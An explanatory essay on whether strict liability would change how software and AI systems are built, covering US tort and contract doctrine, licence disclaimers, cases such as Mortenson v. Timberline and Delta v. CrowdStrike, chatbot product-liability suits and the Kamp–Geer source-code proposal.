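# Would Strict Liability for Software Defects Change How Software and AI Systems Are Built and Tested?

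## What do strict liability, negligence and defect mean?

Software liability law decides who bears the loss when a program fails. In the United States, that has mostly been the customer. *Bad Code* (Chong, 2013), a series of essays on the subject, describes how courts have interpreted software licences in ways that let vendors disclaim almost all responsibility for defects. The decades-old debate over whether to change this began with embedded software malfunctions that injured or killed people, and turned towards security holes as cybercrime grew. One proposed change is strict liability, under which a vendor pays for the harm its defects cause whether or not it was careless. Supporters expect that vendors who have to pay will build and test their software better. AI developers now face the same question in lawsuits over what chatbots told their users.

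American law would treat two hypothetical software failures very differently, even if each came from a mistake in a single line of code. In the first, a small firm's accounting program miscalculates payroll tax, so the firm underpays and owes a $50,000 penalty. In the second, a hospital uses an infusion pump, a machine that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, and a software fault makes it deliver ten times the right dose, injuring the patient.

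### Contract and tort

The accounting firm has a contract with its vendor, and contract law enforces the promises in it. If the vendor promised correct tax figures, the firm can sue for breach of that promise. But the firm has little basis for a contract claim if the licence contains a warranty disclaimer, a term under which the vendor promises nothing about how well the program works.

The patient has no contract with the pump maker, so must rely on tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) quotes a Congressional Research Service definition of torts as acts or omissions that "cause legally cognizable harm to persons or property". State judges have made most of this law case by case, so few of its rules hold in every state.

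*Are Apps Products?* (Sanchez, 2025) recounts that nineteenth-century courts let an injured person sue a manufacturer only if the two had a direct contract, a requirement called "privity". That suited an economy of local craftsmen, but once factories sold through distributors and shops, hardly any injured buyer had such a contract. New York's highest court dropped the requirement in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), holding that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the people who use its product if careless manufacture would endanger them.

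### Negligence and the two kinds of strict liability

*MacPherson* was a negligence case. Negligence is liability that depends on proof that the defendant took less than reasonable care. The patient has to show that the pump maker owed a duty of care, that it fell short of that duty, and that the shortfall caused an injury the law compensates. Proving the shortfall is usually the hard part. The patient's lawyers must find out how the company specified, wrote and tested the dosing code, which the company already knows, and then persuade a jury that a reasonable company would have done it differently. As a result, Sanchez notes, if negligence is the only rule, a manufacturer can save money by skipping precautions that no plaintiff is likely to find out about.

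Strict liability removes the question of care. American law has two main forms of it relevant here, and they require different proof.

Strict liability for products comes from section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1965. Restatements are summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, and are not binding until a court or legislature adopts them. The vast majority of states have adopted section 402A, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a casebook chapter that reprints it. Under this section, a business that sells a product in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition must pay for the physical harm it causes. This applies even if the business "exercised all possible care" and the victim bought nothing from it.

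Under strict liability, the patient still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The maker does not have to pay every time its product hurts someone. Open Casebook gives the example of a car that crashed into a bike shop, where nothing about the crash suggested that the car was faulty. A pump that correctly delivers the dose a nurse mistyped may not be defective either.

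The other form of strict liability covers abnormally dangerous activities, and the victim need not prove a defect. In the standard example, a contractor whose blasting cracks a neighbour's wall pays for the damage even if the charge was sound and the crew did everything right. Courts reserve the category for uncommon activities that carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when done with reasonable care. Selling payroll software and running a hospital pump clearly fall outside it, but whether any AI development belongs there is disputed. A pump maker can avoid liability under the first form by making pumps without defects, whereas a blaster can only blast less, blast somewhere else, or pay for the damage.

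### Three kinds of defect

The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, published by the American Law Institute in 1998, recognises three kinds of defect.

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design. Suppose one pump leaves the factory with a corrupted copy of the dosing software while all the others work. The maker is liable for that pump however good its quality control was, so liability for manufacturing defects is strict. A design defect is a flaw in the plan, so it is present in every copy. For example, the code as written might make every pump of that model overdose. A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable danger. For example, the manual might not mention that the pump resets its dose limit whenever someone changes the battery.

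The label can decide a case. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), which CALI excerpts, the rear axle of a nearly new pickup came apart and the truck hit two parked cars. The driver said the axle had failed first. Ford said the collision had torn it loose. A jury found a manufacturing defect and awarded $215,380, but the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial, because nobody had asked the jury whether the truck departed from Ford's specifications. Without that question the jurors might really have been blaming the design, and for a design defect Texas demands proof of a safer alternative. The court added that a malfunction alone does not generally prove a defect. (Lawyers dispute whether an ordinary software bug is a departure from the design or a part of it.)

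The word "strict" has become misleading for design defects. Under the 1998 text, a design is defective when a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out makes the product "not reasonably safe". Negligence also depends on foreseeability and reasonableness. Suppose a check that stops the pump at ten times the usual dose would add $20 to the cost of each unit and prevent an average of $200 in injuries per unit. Leaving out the check makes the design defective. A jury deciding a negligence claim would compare the same two numbers and find the maker careless. If the check cost $500, the maker would probably win under either rule.

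The design test is still stricter than negligence in some respects. Courts judge the product rather than the engineers' conduct, so a maker cannot win just by showing that it followed a respected development process. A distributor that had no hand in the design is liable as well. But the test is much less strict than section 402A, the 1965 rule, which Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes as a broad strict liability rule and contrasts with the Third Restatement. The Third Restatement's former reporters, Henderson and Twerski, have since proposed that plaintiffs in warning cases should also have to offer a "reasonable alternative warning". The alternative-design requirement remains controversial, and not every state imposes it. In states that do, a statute that created "strict liability for software defects" but left courts to define "defect" might demand little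 more of a vendor than negligence law does.

### The economic loss rule

The accounting firm lost only money. The economic loss rule generally bars tort claims for purely financial loss, which courts leave to contract law.

A court has already applied the rule to a case much like the firm's. Hou-Tex, a Texas oil and gas company, hired a geological contractor to help choose a drilling site. The contractor interpreted the seismic data with a program called SeisVision, which had a bug that made it miscalculate on plots of land with irregular boundaries. Hou-Tex drilled about 1,300 feet from the right place and got a dry hole. The vendor, Landmark Graphics, had known of the bug since August 1995, five months before drilling began. It fixed the bug but sent the new version to only some customers, not including Hou-Tex's contractor.

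Landmark paid nothing. In *Hou-Tex, Inc. v. Landmark Graphics* (2000), the Fourteenth Court of Appeals held that the economic loss rule barred the negligence claim because the bug had physically harmed no person or property. The claim for breach of implied warranty failed because Hou-Tex had not bought the software itself, and the "as is" terms in Landmark's agreements defeated the claim for breach of express warranty. Strict liability would not have helped Hou-Tex either, since the Texas Supreme Court first announced the economic loss rule in a strict product liability case. A reform that made vendors strictly liable but left this rule alone would exclude the accounting firm's loss and a large share of the harm that ordinary business software does.

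The rule doesn't apply to the injured patient, because bodily injury is the central case for tort. If the pump burns out and damages nothing else, the hospital can claim only under its contract, since tort covers damage to property "other than the defective product itself", as FindLaw quotes the Restatement. If the pump leaks and ruins the monitor beside it, the hospital can sue in tort for the monitor.

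"Other property" can be hard to define when software controls a machine. Golden Spread, a Texas utility, contracted with Emerson to replace the control system on one of its steam turbines. During testing in March 2015, the turbine lost power, and the new software shut off a lubricant pump while the turbine was still spinning, causing it to overheat. Golden Spread sued for more than $8 million and lost. Wiener (2020), in *Golden Spread Electric Cooperative v. Emerson Process Management Power & Water Solutions*, wrote for a federal appeals court that the utility had bargained for an upgraded turbine, so the software had damaged the product it belonged to rather than other property.

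Wiener gave the usual two justifications for the rule. Financial harm spreads much further than physical harm, so a seller could face unlimited claims, and commercial parties can divide such risks in advance and adjust the price. The second fits this case well, because the two companies had negotiated specifically over liability. The court also noted that the control system had sent the wrong commands rather than caught fire, which looked more like a failure to deliver what the contract promised than a dangerous defect. That reasoning is more worrying for anyone who hopes tort law will discipline software makers, because most software that damages machinery does so by sending wrong commands. The court was predicting Texas law in a case it called close, so courts in other states may well decide differently.

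### Product, service or information

Strict product liability also applies only to products. Bexis (2023), a blogger on the defence side of product litigation, points out that the Third Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use ..." and excludes services. Things such as electricity can qualify if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. The classification matters because someone harmed by a service ordinarily has to prove negligence.

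The pump, including its software, clearly counts as a product because it is a physical device. The accounting program is harder to classify. The law firm Reed Smith's *Courts redefining software as product generates new risks* summarises courts' reasons for not treating software as a product: it is intangible, vendors often license it instead of selling it, and its failures look like bad service or a broken contract. Some states' statutes define a product as something tangible, and Berbari and Laws cite Tennessee and Ohio as examples. Courts have also traditionally rejected product claims over inaccurate content on the ground that information is not a product, a test that Reutiman thinks is no longer useful.

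Whether software counts as a product has never been fully settled. In Hou-Tex's case, the Fourteenth Court of Appeals accepted SeisVision as a product for the purposes of the appeal because it was a highly technical tool for turning data into graphics, but said that not all software would qualify. Sanchez found that, as of 2025, no American appeals court had directly decided whether consumer software is a product.

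Some trial courts have begun to treat parts of apps as products. In a 2023 ruling on claims that social media had harmed young users, the federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers examined each allegedly defective feature rather than asking only whether a whole app is a product. She found that parental controls and age verification, for example, were enough like tangible things to count. Sanchez reports that other trial courts then used her approach for Uber and Grindr. In May 2025 another federal judge, Anne Conway, let design-defect claims proceed against the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after a 14-year-old user's suicide. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. The case settled before an appeals court could review that ruling, according to scenarica's *The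 Warning Label*.

In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve such cases under the name ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports four further private suits in October, which the group behind them expects to join the same proceeding.

OpenAI and Google still dispute that product liability applies to chatbots. OpenAI has told a Florida federal court that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026), Google argues that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable targets for product claims, which is close to the older argument that information is not a product. The European Union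 settled the question with a 2024 directive that defines software and AI as products, which Lubin's *On Software Bugs and Legal Bugs* (2025) contrasts with the uncertainty in American law.

### What "built and tested" covers

Liability can affect software work at several stages, some more easily than others. Work starts with design choices, such as whether the pump has a second, independent check on the dose, or what a chatbot does when a user mentions suicide. In code review, one engineer reads another's changes before they go into the program. In testing, engineers run the software on cases where the right answer is known, and in red-teaming, people try to make it fail or misbehave. Someone then has to decide whether to release it, based on whatever evidence the tests have produced and often against a deadline. After release, developers monitor the software for failures in real use and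 issue updates to correct them.

Chong distinguishes bugs from design flaws. Bugs tend to be local coding errors that automated tools may detect, while design flaws lie deeper in the architecture and can be harder to find and fix. A vendor that responded to liability only by running more tests would probably remove many bugs but few design flaws.

The traditional rule fits updates least well. Under the Third Restatement, liability depends on whether a product was defective "at the time of sale or distribution". That works for a ladder, but software keeps changing after it is sold. Landmark's worst failing also came after the sale, when it had a corrected program and did not send it to everyone who needed it. Many states recognise a separate duty to warn customers after a sale, but that duty is one of reasonable care, so even a customer with a physical injury would have to prove negligence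 on this point.

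## How do software licences and AI terms of use exclude liability?

A vendor that drafts its own licence can usually limit a customer's claim to a refund. Suppose the accounting firm with the $50,000 tax penalty pays $1,200 a year for its program. A typical licence contains five clauses that make it harder for the firm to recover the $50,000 from the vendor.

The main American law on clauses that exclude liability is Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a statute on the sale of goods that every state except Louisiana has adopted. Article 2 sets default rules and lets the parties change most of them. Courts have often applied it to packaged software. Subscription software used over the internet looks more like a service, and courts apply ordinary contract law to services, often with the same result.

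### Five clauses

The "as is" clause removes promises that the law would otherwise add to the sale. By default, a merchant promises that its goods are fit for their ordinary purpose (the implied warranty of merchantability). A seller that knows the buyer is relying on its advice for some special purpose also promises that the goods suit that purpose. Section 2-316 lets the seller drop both promises with words such as "as is". A written disclaimer that names merchantability must be conspicuous, which is why so many licences contain a block of capital letters. Express promises are harder to disclaim. If the vendor's brochure stated that the program calculates payroll tax correctly in all fifty states, a general disclaimer would not cancel that statement. But a clause stating that the licence is the entire agreement might prevent the buyer from relying on the brochure in court.

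Many vendors give a narrow warranty, for example that the program will substantially match its manual for 90 days, and limit the remedy to repair, replacement or a refund. Section 2-719 allows this. If the remedy "fails of its essential purpose", as when the vendor tries for months to fix a bug and fails, the buyer regains the Code's ordinary remedies. Courts disagree about whether the next clause still binds the buyer in that case.

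The exclusion of consequential damages usually matters most. Direct damages cover the shortfall in the product's value, so for the firm they could hardly exceed the price of the program. Consequential damages cover losses that follow from the failure, including the tax penalty. Nearly all the serious harm from business software is consequential. Section 2-719(3) allows the exclusion unless it is unconscionable, meaning so unfair that a court will not enforce it. The Code presumes that the exclusion is unconscionable for bodily injury from consumer goods, but not for commercial losses.

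A liability cap then limits any remaining claims, often to the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. The firm could recover at most $1,200, or 2.4% of its penalty. Article 2 has no separate rule on caps, and courts generally treat them as another limit on remedies under section 2-719.

An arbitration clause moves the dispute from a court to a private arbitrator and often bans class actions. It is enforceable mainly under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 rather than Article 2. The ban matters most when a bug costs many customers a small amount each, since hardly anyone will start a case alone over $300. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such clauses. In *Brower v. Gateway 2000* (1998), a New York court rejected a computer seller's clause that required buyers to use a French arbitration organisation and pay $4,000 in advance, half of it non-refundable.

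### Mortenson v. Timberline

A case about a construction bid tested several of these clauses. Mortenson, a nationwide building contractor, ordered eight copies of Timberline's bidding program through a local dealer in July 1993. That December it used the program to prepare a bid for work at Harborview Medical Center, a Seattle hospital. On the day of the bid, the program displayed the message "Abort: Cannot find alternate" 19 times. Mortenson submitted the bid anyway, won the job, and then discovered that its bid was about $1.95 million lower than intended. ENR's *Liability Disclaimers Lead Way As Digital Age Issues Weigh In* puts the bid at $70 million, so the error was just under 3%.

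Timberline had found a bug in the program before Mortenson ordered it. In *M.A. Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation*, Justice Johnson (2000) quotes an internal Timberline memo dated 26 May 1993, almost seven weeks before the order. The memo described "two rather obscure problems" that appeared only when four conditions were met, and concluded that the bug did not seem major. Other customers had apparently encountered it, and some received a newer version. Timberline's lead programmer later acknowledged that the four steps in the memo could reproduce Mortenson's error message. No court decided whether the bug caused Mortenson's low bid, because Timberline won without a trial.

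Timberline won because of its licence, which it had printed on every diskette pouch and inside the cover of the manuals. The licence excluded lost profits and all other consequential damages and capped Timberline's liability at the licence fee. These limits applied to claims in contract, negligence or "strict tort". A law that made vendors strictly liable but left such clauses enforceable would therefore not have helped Mortenson.

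Mortenson first argued that the licence had never become part of its contract, because the dealer had signed Mortenson's purchase order before the licence arrived in the box. Mortenson's chief estimator said that the dealer had opened the packaging and installed the program, and that nobody at Mortenson saw the terms, but the dealer remembered finding the package already open. In a similar case in 1991, *Step-Saver v. Wyse*, a federal appeals court had held that terms printed on a software box came too late to bind the buyer.

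The Washington Supreme Court instead followed *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). In that case, another federal appeals court held that a vendor may supply its terms with the product and treat use as acceptance, if the buyer can return the product for a refund. Because Mortenson had used the program, the Washington court held that it had agreed to the licence, whether or not anyone had read it. The court also noted that Mortenson had been using licensed Timberline software since at least 1990, and that nobody disputed the evidence that such licences were standard throughout the industry. Justice Sanders dissented, arguing that the signed purchase order had already completed the contract and that the licence was only a proposal to change it. He would have sent the case back to determine whether Mortenson had accepted the proposal.

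Mortenson also argued that the clause was unconscionable, partly because Timberline had kept quiet about the bug. The court said it had to judge the clause as of the day the parties made the contract, and that hidden defects discovered later did not count. It relied on an earlier decision that quoted the Code's official comment, which describes these exclusions as allocating "unknown or undeterminable risks".

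That reasoning fits the facts badly, because Timberline knew about the bug when Mortenson ordered the software and Mortenson did not. Under this ruling, a vendor that conceals a known bug from a business customer owes no more in a warranty claim than one that never found it, so the clause also gives vendors less reason to tell customers about bugs found in testing. A customer in Mortenson's position might do better by suing for fraud, but it would have to prove intent to deceive, and a memo calling the bug obscure would help the vendor.

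### The MIT licence and the terms of AI companies

The MIT licence, fewer than 200 words long and used by many open-source projects, goes further than Timberline's. It offers the code "as is" and excludes all liability rather than capping it. In most cases, however, the user has paid the developers nothing and can read and change the code.

AI companies use similar language for a paid product that the user can't inspect. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individuals and Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms both provided the service "as is". OpenAI capped its liability at the greater of $100 and the amount the user had paid over the previous twelve months. Anthropic used the same formula but counted only six months of payments. Someone who had paid $20 a month for a year could therefore claim up to $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, and a free user up to $100 from either. OpenAI also required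 arbitration unless the user opted out within 30 days, while Anthropic left disputes to the courts in California. Both companies revise their terms often, so these details may have changed.

Business customers got better terms. Both companies capped liability at twelve months' fees, which can be substantial for a large customer. Both also gave an indemnity for intellectual property claims, promising to defend the customer and pay the damages if an outsider sued because the service had infringed their rights. If a model reproduced a copyrighted passage in a customer's advertisement, for example, the developer would take over the lawsuit. The indemnity did not cover losses from wrong answers, so the customer would bear the loss if the model put the wrong price in the advertisement.

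Conventional software companies limit their liability in much the same way. According to its report to investors for the quarter to April 2026, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike usually warrants that its cloud services will perform in line with general industry standards and, in material respects, with its help documentation. It also generally indemnifies customers against intellectual property claims. Customers of one managed service get a limited warranty for some of the costs of a security breach, and CrowdStrike has bought insurance to cover payouts under that warranty. The company reports that none of these obligations has cost it a material amount.

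Vendors probably find infringement easier to cover because they choose what goes into the product and can prepare one defence for every customer. Losses from malfunction depend on what each customer was doing at the time, and one bad update can cause losses for all of them at once.

Consumers get weaker contract terms than businesses do, but the law protects them more. Besides the presumption about bodily injury, the federal Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act of 1975 forbids a company that gives a written warranty on a consumer product to disclaim the implied warranties entirely. The Act covers tangible products, however, so it is doubtful that it applies to a downloaded program or a chatbot. A few states, including Massachusetts, void such disclaimers in consumer sales even when the seller gives no written warranty. The European Union forbids companies to use a contract to exclude liability under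 its new product liability law.

### Claims that the terms do not stop

Most states will not enforce a cap or exclusion against deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence, which is roughly an extreme departure from ordinary care. To avoid the cap this way, a customer has to prove much worse conduct than an ordinary negligence claim requires. Lawyers told TechTarget that proving gross negligence can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees, if not millions, so the exception is of little use to a customer with a $50,000 loss.

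Unconscionability rarely helps a business either. The Washington court presumed that exclusions in purely commercial contracts were valid, and doubted whether an exclusion of consequential damages between businesses could ever be too harsh to enforce. Consumers have a better chance, particularly against terms that make it impractical to bring a claim, like the arbitration clause in *Brower*.

Contract terms matter much less when a product physically injures someone. Under section 18 of the Third Restatement, a seller's disclaimers and liability limits do not defeat an otherwise valid product liability claim for bodily harm from a new product. So the maker of the infusion pump can't rely on its contract with the hospital to avoid paying the patient. This rule makes the dispute over whether chatbots are products more important to AI companies. If a court classes a chatbot as a service, the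 validity of the terms depends on state rules about waiving negligence claims, which vary a good deal.

A contract generally doesn't bind outsiders such as the patient, but the economic loss rule still applies to them. If a supplier's invoices go unpaid because an accounting program failed, the supplier isn't bound by the licence but probably still has no claim against the vendor. Contracts can also determine who ultimately pays when an outsider wins. OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms have required customers to indemnify the developer against some third-party claims, such as those arising from prohibited uses, so a developer that loses in court may recover the money from the company that deployed its model.

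### Delta v. CrowdStrike

A lawsuit by Delta Air Lines is now testing a liability cap against a very large loss. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software, Falcon. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one program's failure can crash the whole computer. More than 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, according to Delta's *Complaint* (2024). Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025), and puts its direct losses at more than $500 million.

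Delta sued in a Georgia state court that October. It alleges that CrowdStrike can't have tested the update on even one computer, because the update would have crashed it. It also alleges that CrowdStrike released the update to all customers at once rather than in stages, and installed it on Delta's machines although Delta had not turned on automatic updates. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's long recovery on its outdated systems and refusal of help. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* notes that American and United were almost back to normal within three days, while Delta took five.

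CrowdStrike's main defence is its June 2022 contract with Delta, which excludes consequential damages and caps liability. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* quotes a statement from CrowdStrike's lawyer that any remaining claims would be capped "in the single-digit-millions of dollars", which would be less than 2% of what Delta says it lost. In a motion reported by NBC Philadelphia, CrowdStrike also invoked Georgia's economic loss rule and argued that Delta was presenting a contract claim as a tort.

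Delta's complaint originally included a strict product liability claim. Delta withdrew it before the judge ruled, according to CRN. Delta's best chance of recovering more than the cap is now through its claims for gross negligence and computer trespass, which both depend on what it can prove about CrowdStrike's conduct.

In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let both claims proceed and narrowed a fraud claim. On gross negligence, she relied on the allegation about testing a single computer and on an admission by CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong". She found Delta's general arguments for escaping the economic loss rule unpersuasive. At this stage a Georgia judge has to let a claim continue unless it is certain to fail, so Ellerbe decided only that Delta's allegations, if true, could amount to gross negligence. CrowdStrike told investors in June 2026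 that the two sides were still exchanging evidence and reported no ruling on the cap.

The outage has cost CrowdStrike money in the meantime. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in the company's annual accounts, records $60.1 million in expenses from the outage and related matters in the year to January 2025 and $117.7 million the following year, after insurance. Another $18.1 million in the next quarter brings the total to about $196 million. Little of this appears to be compensation. The company describes its settlement offers to customers as immaterial and says its insurers will cover them in full, although it separately gave customers "commitment packages".

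Customers and their own insurers have absorbed much of the remaining losses. United Airlines claimed on its cyber insurance, and seven insurers paid. The airline is suing an eighth for a $5 million share, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026).

Stranded passengers also sued CrowdStrike for negligence and public nuisance. CrowdStrike's contract with the airlines did not bind the passengers, but they lost because a federal court in Texas held that the Airline Deregulation Act overrides state-law claims related to airline services, as CrowdStrike (2025) announced. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) affirmed the dismissal in May 2026 without giving reasons. In January 2026, however, a federal judge let passengers pursue some claims against Delta (Caulder, 2026, *Delta Customers Get Green Light For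 Tweaked IT Outage Suit*). Delta may have to compensate passengers for an outage that its software vendor caused, and the cap could prevent it from recovering that money from CrowdStrike.

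## What is the case for making closed-source vendors liable?

CrowdStrike's main defence against Delta is a contract that limits its liability. Poul-Henning Kamp, a Danish programmer who helped develop the FreeBSD operating system, has proposed that a vendor should be able to rely on such a limit only if it gives customers its source code. He published the idea in "The Software Industry IS the Problem", a September 2011 column in the programmers' magazine ACM Queue. The security expert Dan Geer (2014) presented it as a joint proposal with Kamp in *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, a talk at the Black Hat conference.

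### The Kamp–Geer proposal

The proposal has three clauses, numbered from zero. Clause 0 leaves deliberate damage to the criminal law.

Under Clause 1, a vendor can limit its liability to a refund by delivering complete source code that the customer can build into a working program, with a licence that lets the customer disable any part of it. The vendor must also list where its components came from, which Geer compares to the ingredients list on processed food. The customer gets no right to change how the program works. The limit applies even if the customer never reads the code.

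Clause 2 would make all other vendors liable for "whatever damage your software causes when it is used normally". Geer's example of normal use is copying product documents from a salesperson's USB stick. If that makes the computer part of a botnet, a network of machines that criminals control remotely, the maker of the operating system would pay. Vendors would get at most five years to improve their products or move to clause 1.

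For the accounting firm with the $50,000 tax penalty, a vendor that supplied its source code would owe $1,200, and a closed-source vendor would owe $50,000. These amounts assume that a legislature also overrode the licence terms and the economic loss rule. The proposal does not mention the economic loss rule, and it leaves the size of the consequences to legislatures and courts.

Geer said that he and Kamp would rather users protect themselves than collect damages. On that view, clause 2 is largely a way to make it expensive for vendors to keep their code secret.

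### Why careful vendors go unrewarded

The argument for the rule starts with buyers' inability to tell good software from bad. Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* applies a model that the economist George Akerlof devised for used cars. A town has 50 good cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which are which. A buyer who might get either kind would offer about $1,500, but nobody will sell a good car for that, so the good cars leave the market and the price falls to around $1,000.

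Suppose one payroll software vendor spends an extra $200 per customer on testing and its rival does not. Their products have the same features, and both vendors make the same claims about them. Customers who can't tell the products apart won't pay the extra $200, so the careful vendor earns less on each sale and has a reason to stop the extra testing.

In *How Security Companies Sucker Us With Lemons*, Bruce Schneier (2007) gives the example of Secustick, a USB memory stick whose maker said it erased itself after too many wrong passwords. Tweakers.net found that the stick did not erase itself or encrypt its data, and that the password was easy to bypass. Schneier, who has written about computer security for decades, admitted that he couldn't tell whether a rival stick from Kingston was any better. In a speech that techpartner.news reported, he said that no functional test separates a securely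 coded product from an insecure one, "so you buy the cheaper one".

Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) argues that the comparison fails because Akerlof's sellers know what they are selling, while security vendors are as ignorant as their customers. Anderson and Moore agree that vendors often don't know how secure their own products are. But Timberline and Landmark knew about the bugs that their customers later ran into, so both situations occur. If vendors are ignorant, requiring them to disclose what they know would achieve little. Liability could still work, because it would give them a reason to find out, and one vendor can usually test a program more cheaply than thousands of customers can separately.

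Cash machines provide some evidence that liability has this effect. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* compares countries with different rules on disputed withdrawals. American banks had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and eventually faced epidemics of fraud, while American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. The countries differed in other ways too, and a bank can see its own fraud losses more easily than a software vendor can see its customers' losses. The comparison is a reason to expect some effect on software vendors, but we can't use it to estimate how large that effect would be.

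Even well-informed buyers would not solve the whole problem, because some of the harm falls on other people. In 2016, attackers hijacked many webcams and video recorders and used them to knock Dyn, an internet infrastructure company, offline, which made Twitter, Reddit and PayPal unavailable for most of a day. The devices still worked for their owners, so the owners had no reason to pay for better security and the makers had no reason to supply it. The blog Schneier on Security called this "a form of invisible pollution" and suggested letting companies like Dyn sue the manufacturers.

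### Why source code should matter

So far, this argument supports making any careless vendor pay, whether or not its code is open. Kamp and Geer add that closed code prevents customers from protecting themselves. A customer who distrusts part of a closed program can't examine or remove that part, or find out which outside components the program contains.

An essay in The New Republic defends the same distinction on the grounds that open-source software gives users "both the cake and the recipe". Users who can examine and change the code become responsible for it, whereas only the vendor controls the security of proprietary code. This fits a principle that Anderson and Moore attribute to legal theorists, that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk.

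The conclusion follows only if having the code lets customers prevent harm. If it doesn't, clause 1 takes away their right to compensation and gives them little in return. Most of the practical objections concern this assumption.

Schneier starts from similar premises but proposes a different rule. Schneier on Security's *Information Security and Externalities* describes how a vendor weighs the cost of more secure software (extra developers, fewer features, a later release) against the cost of patches, bad press and lost sales. The vendor leaves out its customers' losses, and liability would make it count some of them. Schneier wants the vendor to pay only a share of those losses, alongside the attacker and the network's owner, and that share doesn't depend on whether the source code is closed.

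Schneier also seems to want some test of fault. In *Information Security and Liabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2008), he recalls advising a House of Lords committee that vendors should be liable "when they are at fault". The committee agreed, but the British government rejected the idea. In 2024 he welcomed a proposal by Jim Dempsey that would hold vendors responsible for flaws that are easy to find but not for those they couldn't reasonably be expected to find. Schneier linked to Kamp's column in 2011 and called it worth thinking about, but his own position is much closer to negligence than to clause 2.

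### Damage without a defect

The comments below Schneier on Security's *An Interesting Software Liability Proposal* (2011) contain most of the main objections to Kamp's plan. James Grimmelmann, a legal scholar, pointed out that clause 2 is harsher than the law for cars and blenders, although Kamp presented them as the same. Carmakers pay only for damage from defective cars, and Grimmelmann cited the reasonable-alternative-design test for defects. Under clause 2, software vendors would pay for damage that happened in normal use, whether or not the software was defective.

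Suppose a customer encrypts a laptop, forgets the password and loses ten years of financial records. The program worked correctly, and a version that let people in without the password would be worse at keeping out thieves. Product liability law would leave this loss with the customer, but clause 2, read literally, might well put it on the vendor.

Grimmelmann is right about the wording, though Kamp and Geer probably didn't intend that result. Geer explains that vendors under clause 2 must live with "normal product liability", and he ends his USB example by calling the operating system defective. Kamp replied in the comments that legislators, lawyers, judges and juries would have to draw the boundaries.

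Adding the word "defective" to clause 2 would meet the objection. In states that use the alternative-design test, it would also bring the clause close to a negligence standard. A commenter, Nick P, thought that many vendors would fail such a test anyway. He wrote that structured code inspections and safer programming languages have produced software with few defects for years, and that most vendors choose not to use them.

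The strength of that reply depends on the cost. In 2008, another commenter estimated that NASA's nearly bug-free programs cost about ten times the industry average per line. An infusion pump might justify that expense, but a payroll program probably wouldn't, so a court could treat the same bug as a defect in the pump but not in the payroll program.

### Disabling is not repairing

A commenter called Ben noted that customers also need to fix bugs in the functions they use. If the flaw is in the code that handles network traffic, a customer who can only disable functions has to disconnect the program from the network. Mortenson, the building contractor, could not practically have switched off the part of its bidding program that calculated bids.

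Kamp and Geer chose the word "disabling" so that vendors would keep the rest of their copyright. A legislature could instead require a licence that lets customers repair the code and share their repairs. Vendors would give up more, and fewer might accept, but the exemption would then match its purpose. Customers would also need to be able to run the repaired code, which they can't do on a device that accepts only software digitally signed by the manufacturer.

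Hosted software raises a different problem because the customer never receives a copy. One commenter asked whether the operator of a web application would have to hand over its server code, web server and database. Another answered that anyone who pays for a hosted service should have the same protection as someone who buys a program. Much business software is now hosted, and under the rule as written, a hosted service that didn't deliver its code would fall under clause 2.

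### Who can read the code?

Jordan Brown, another commenter, estimated that source code is worthless to 99% of customers. The Ganssle Group's *Software Liability Laws* makes the same point by comparing source code to a medicine's chemical structure printed on its leaflet. Patients can't test the pills, and printing the structure doesn't excuse the manufacturer for a bad batch. It also gives the example of a hybrid car that comes with a disk of source code. If a software error made the brakes fail and killed five people, the carmaker would owe the price of the car under clause 1.

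The brake example shows that clause 1 could reduce injured people's existing rights. As written, it would let the maker of an infusion pump escape most of its present liability by including the source code with the pump. Any workable version would have to exclude bodily injury from the exemption.

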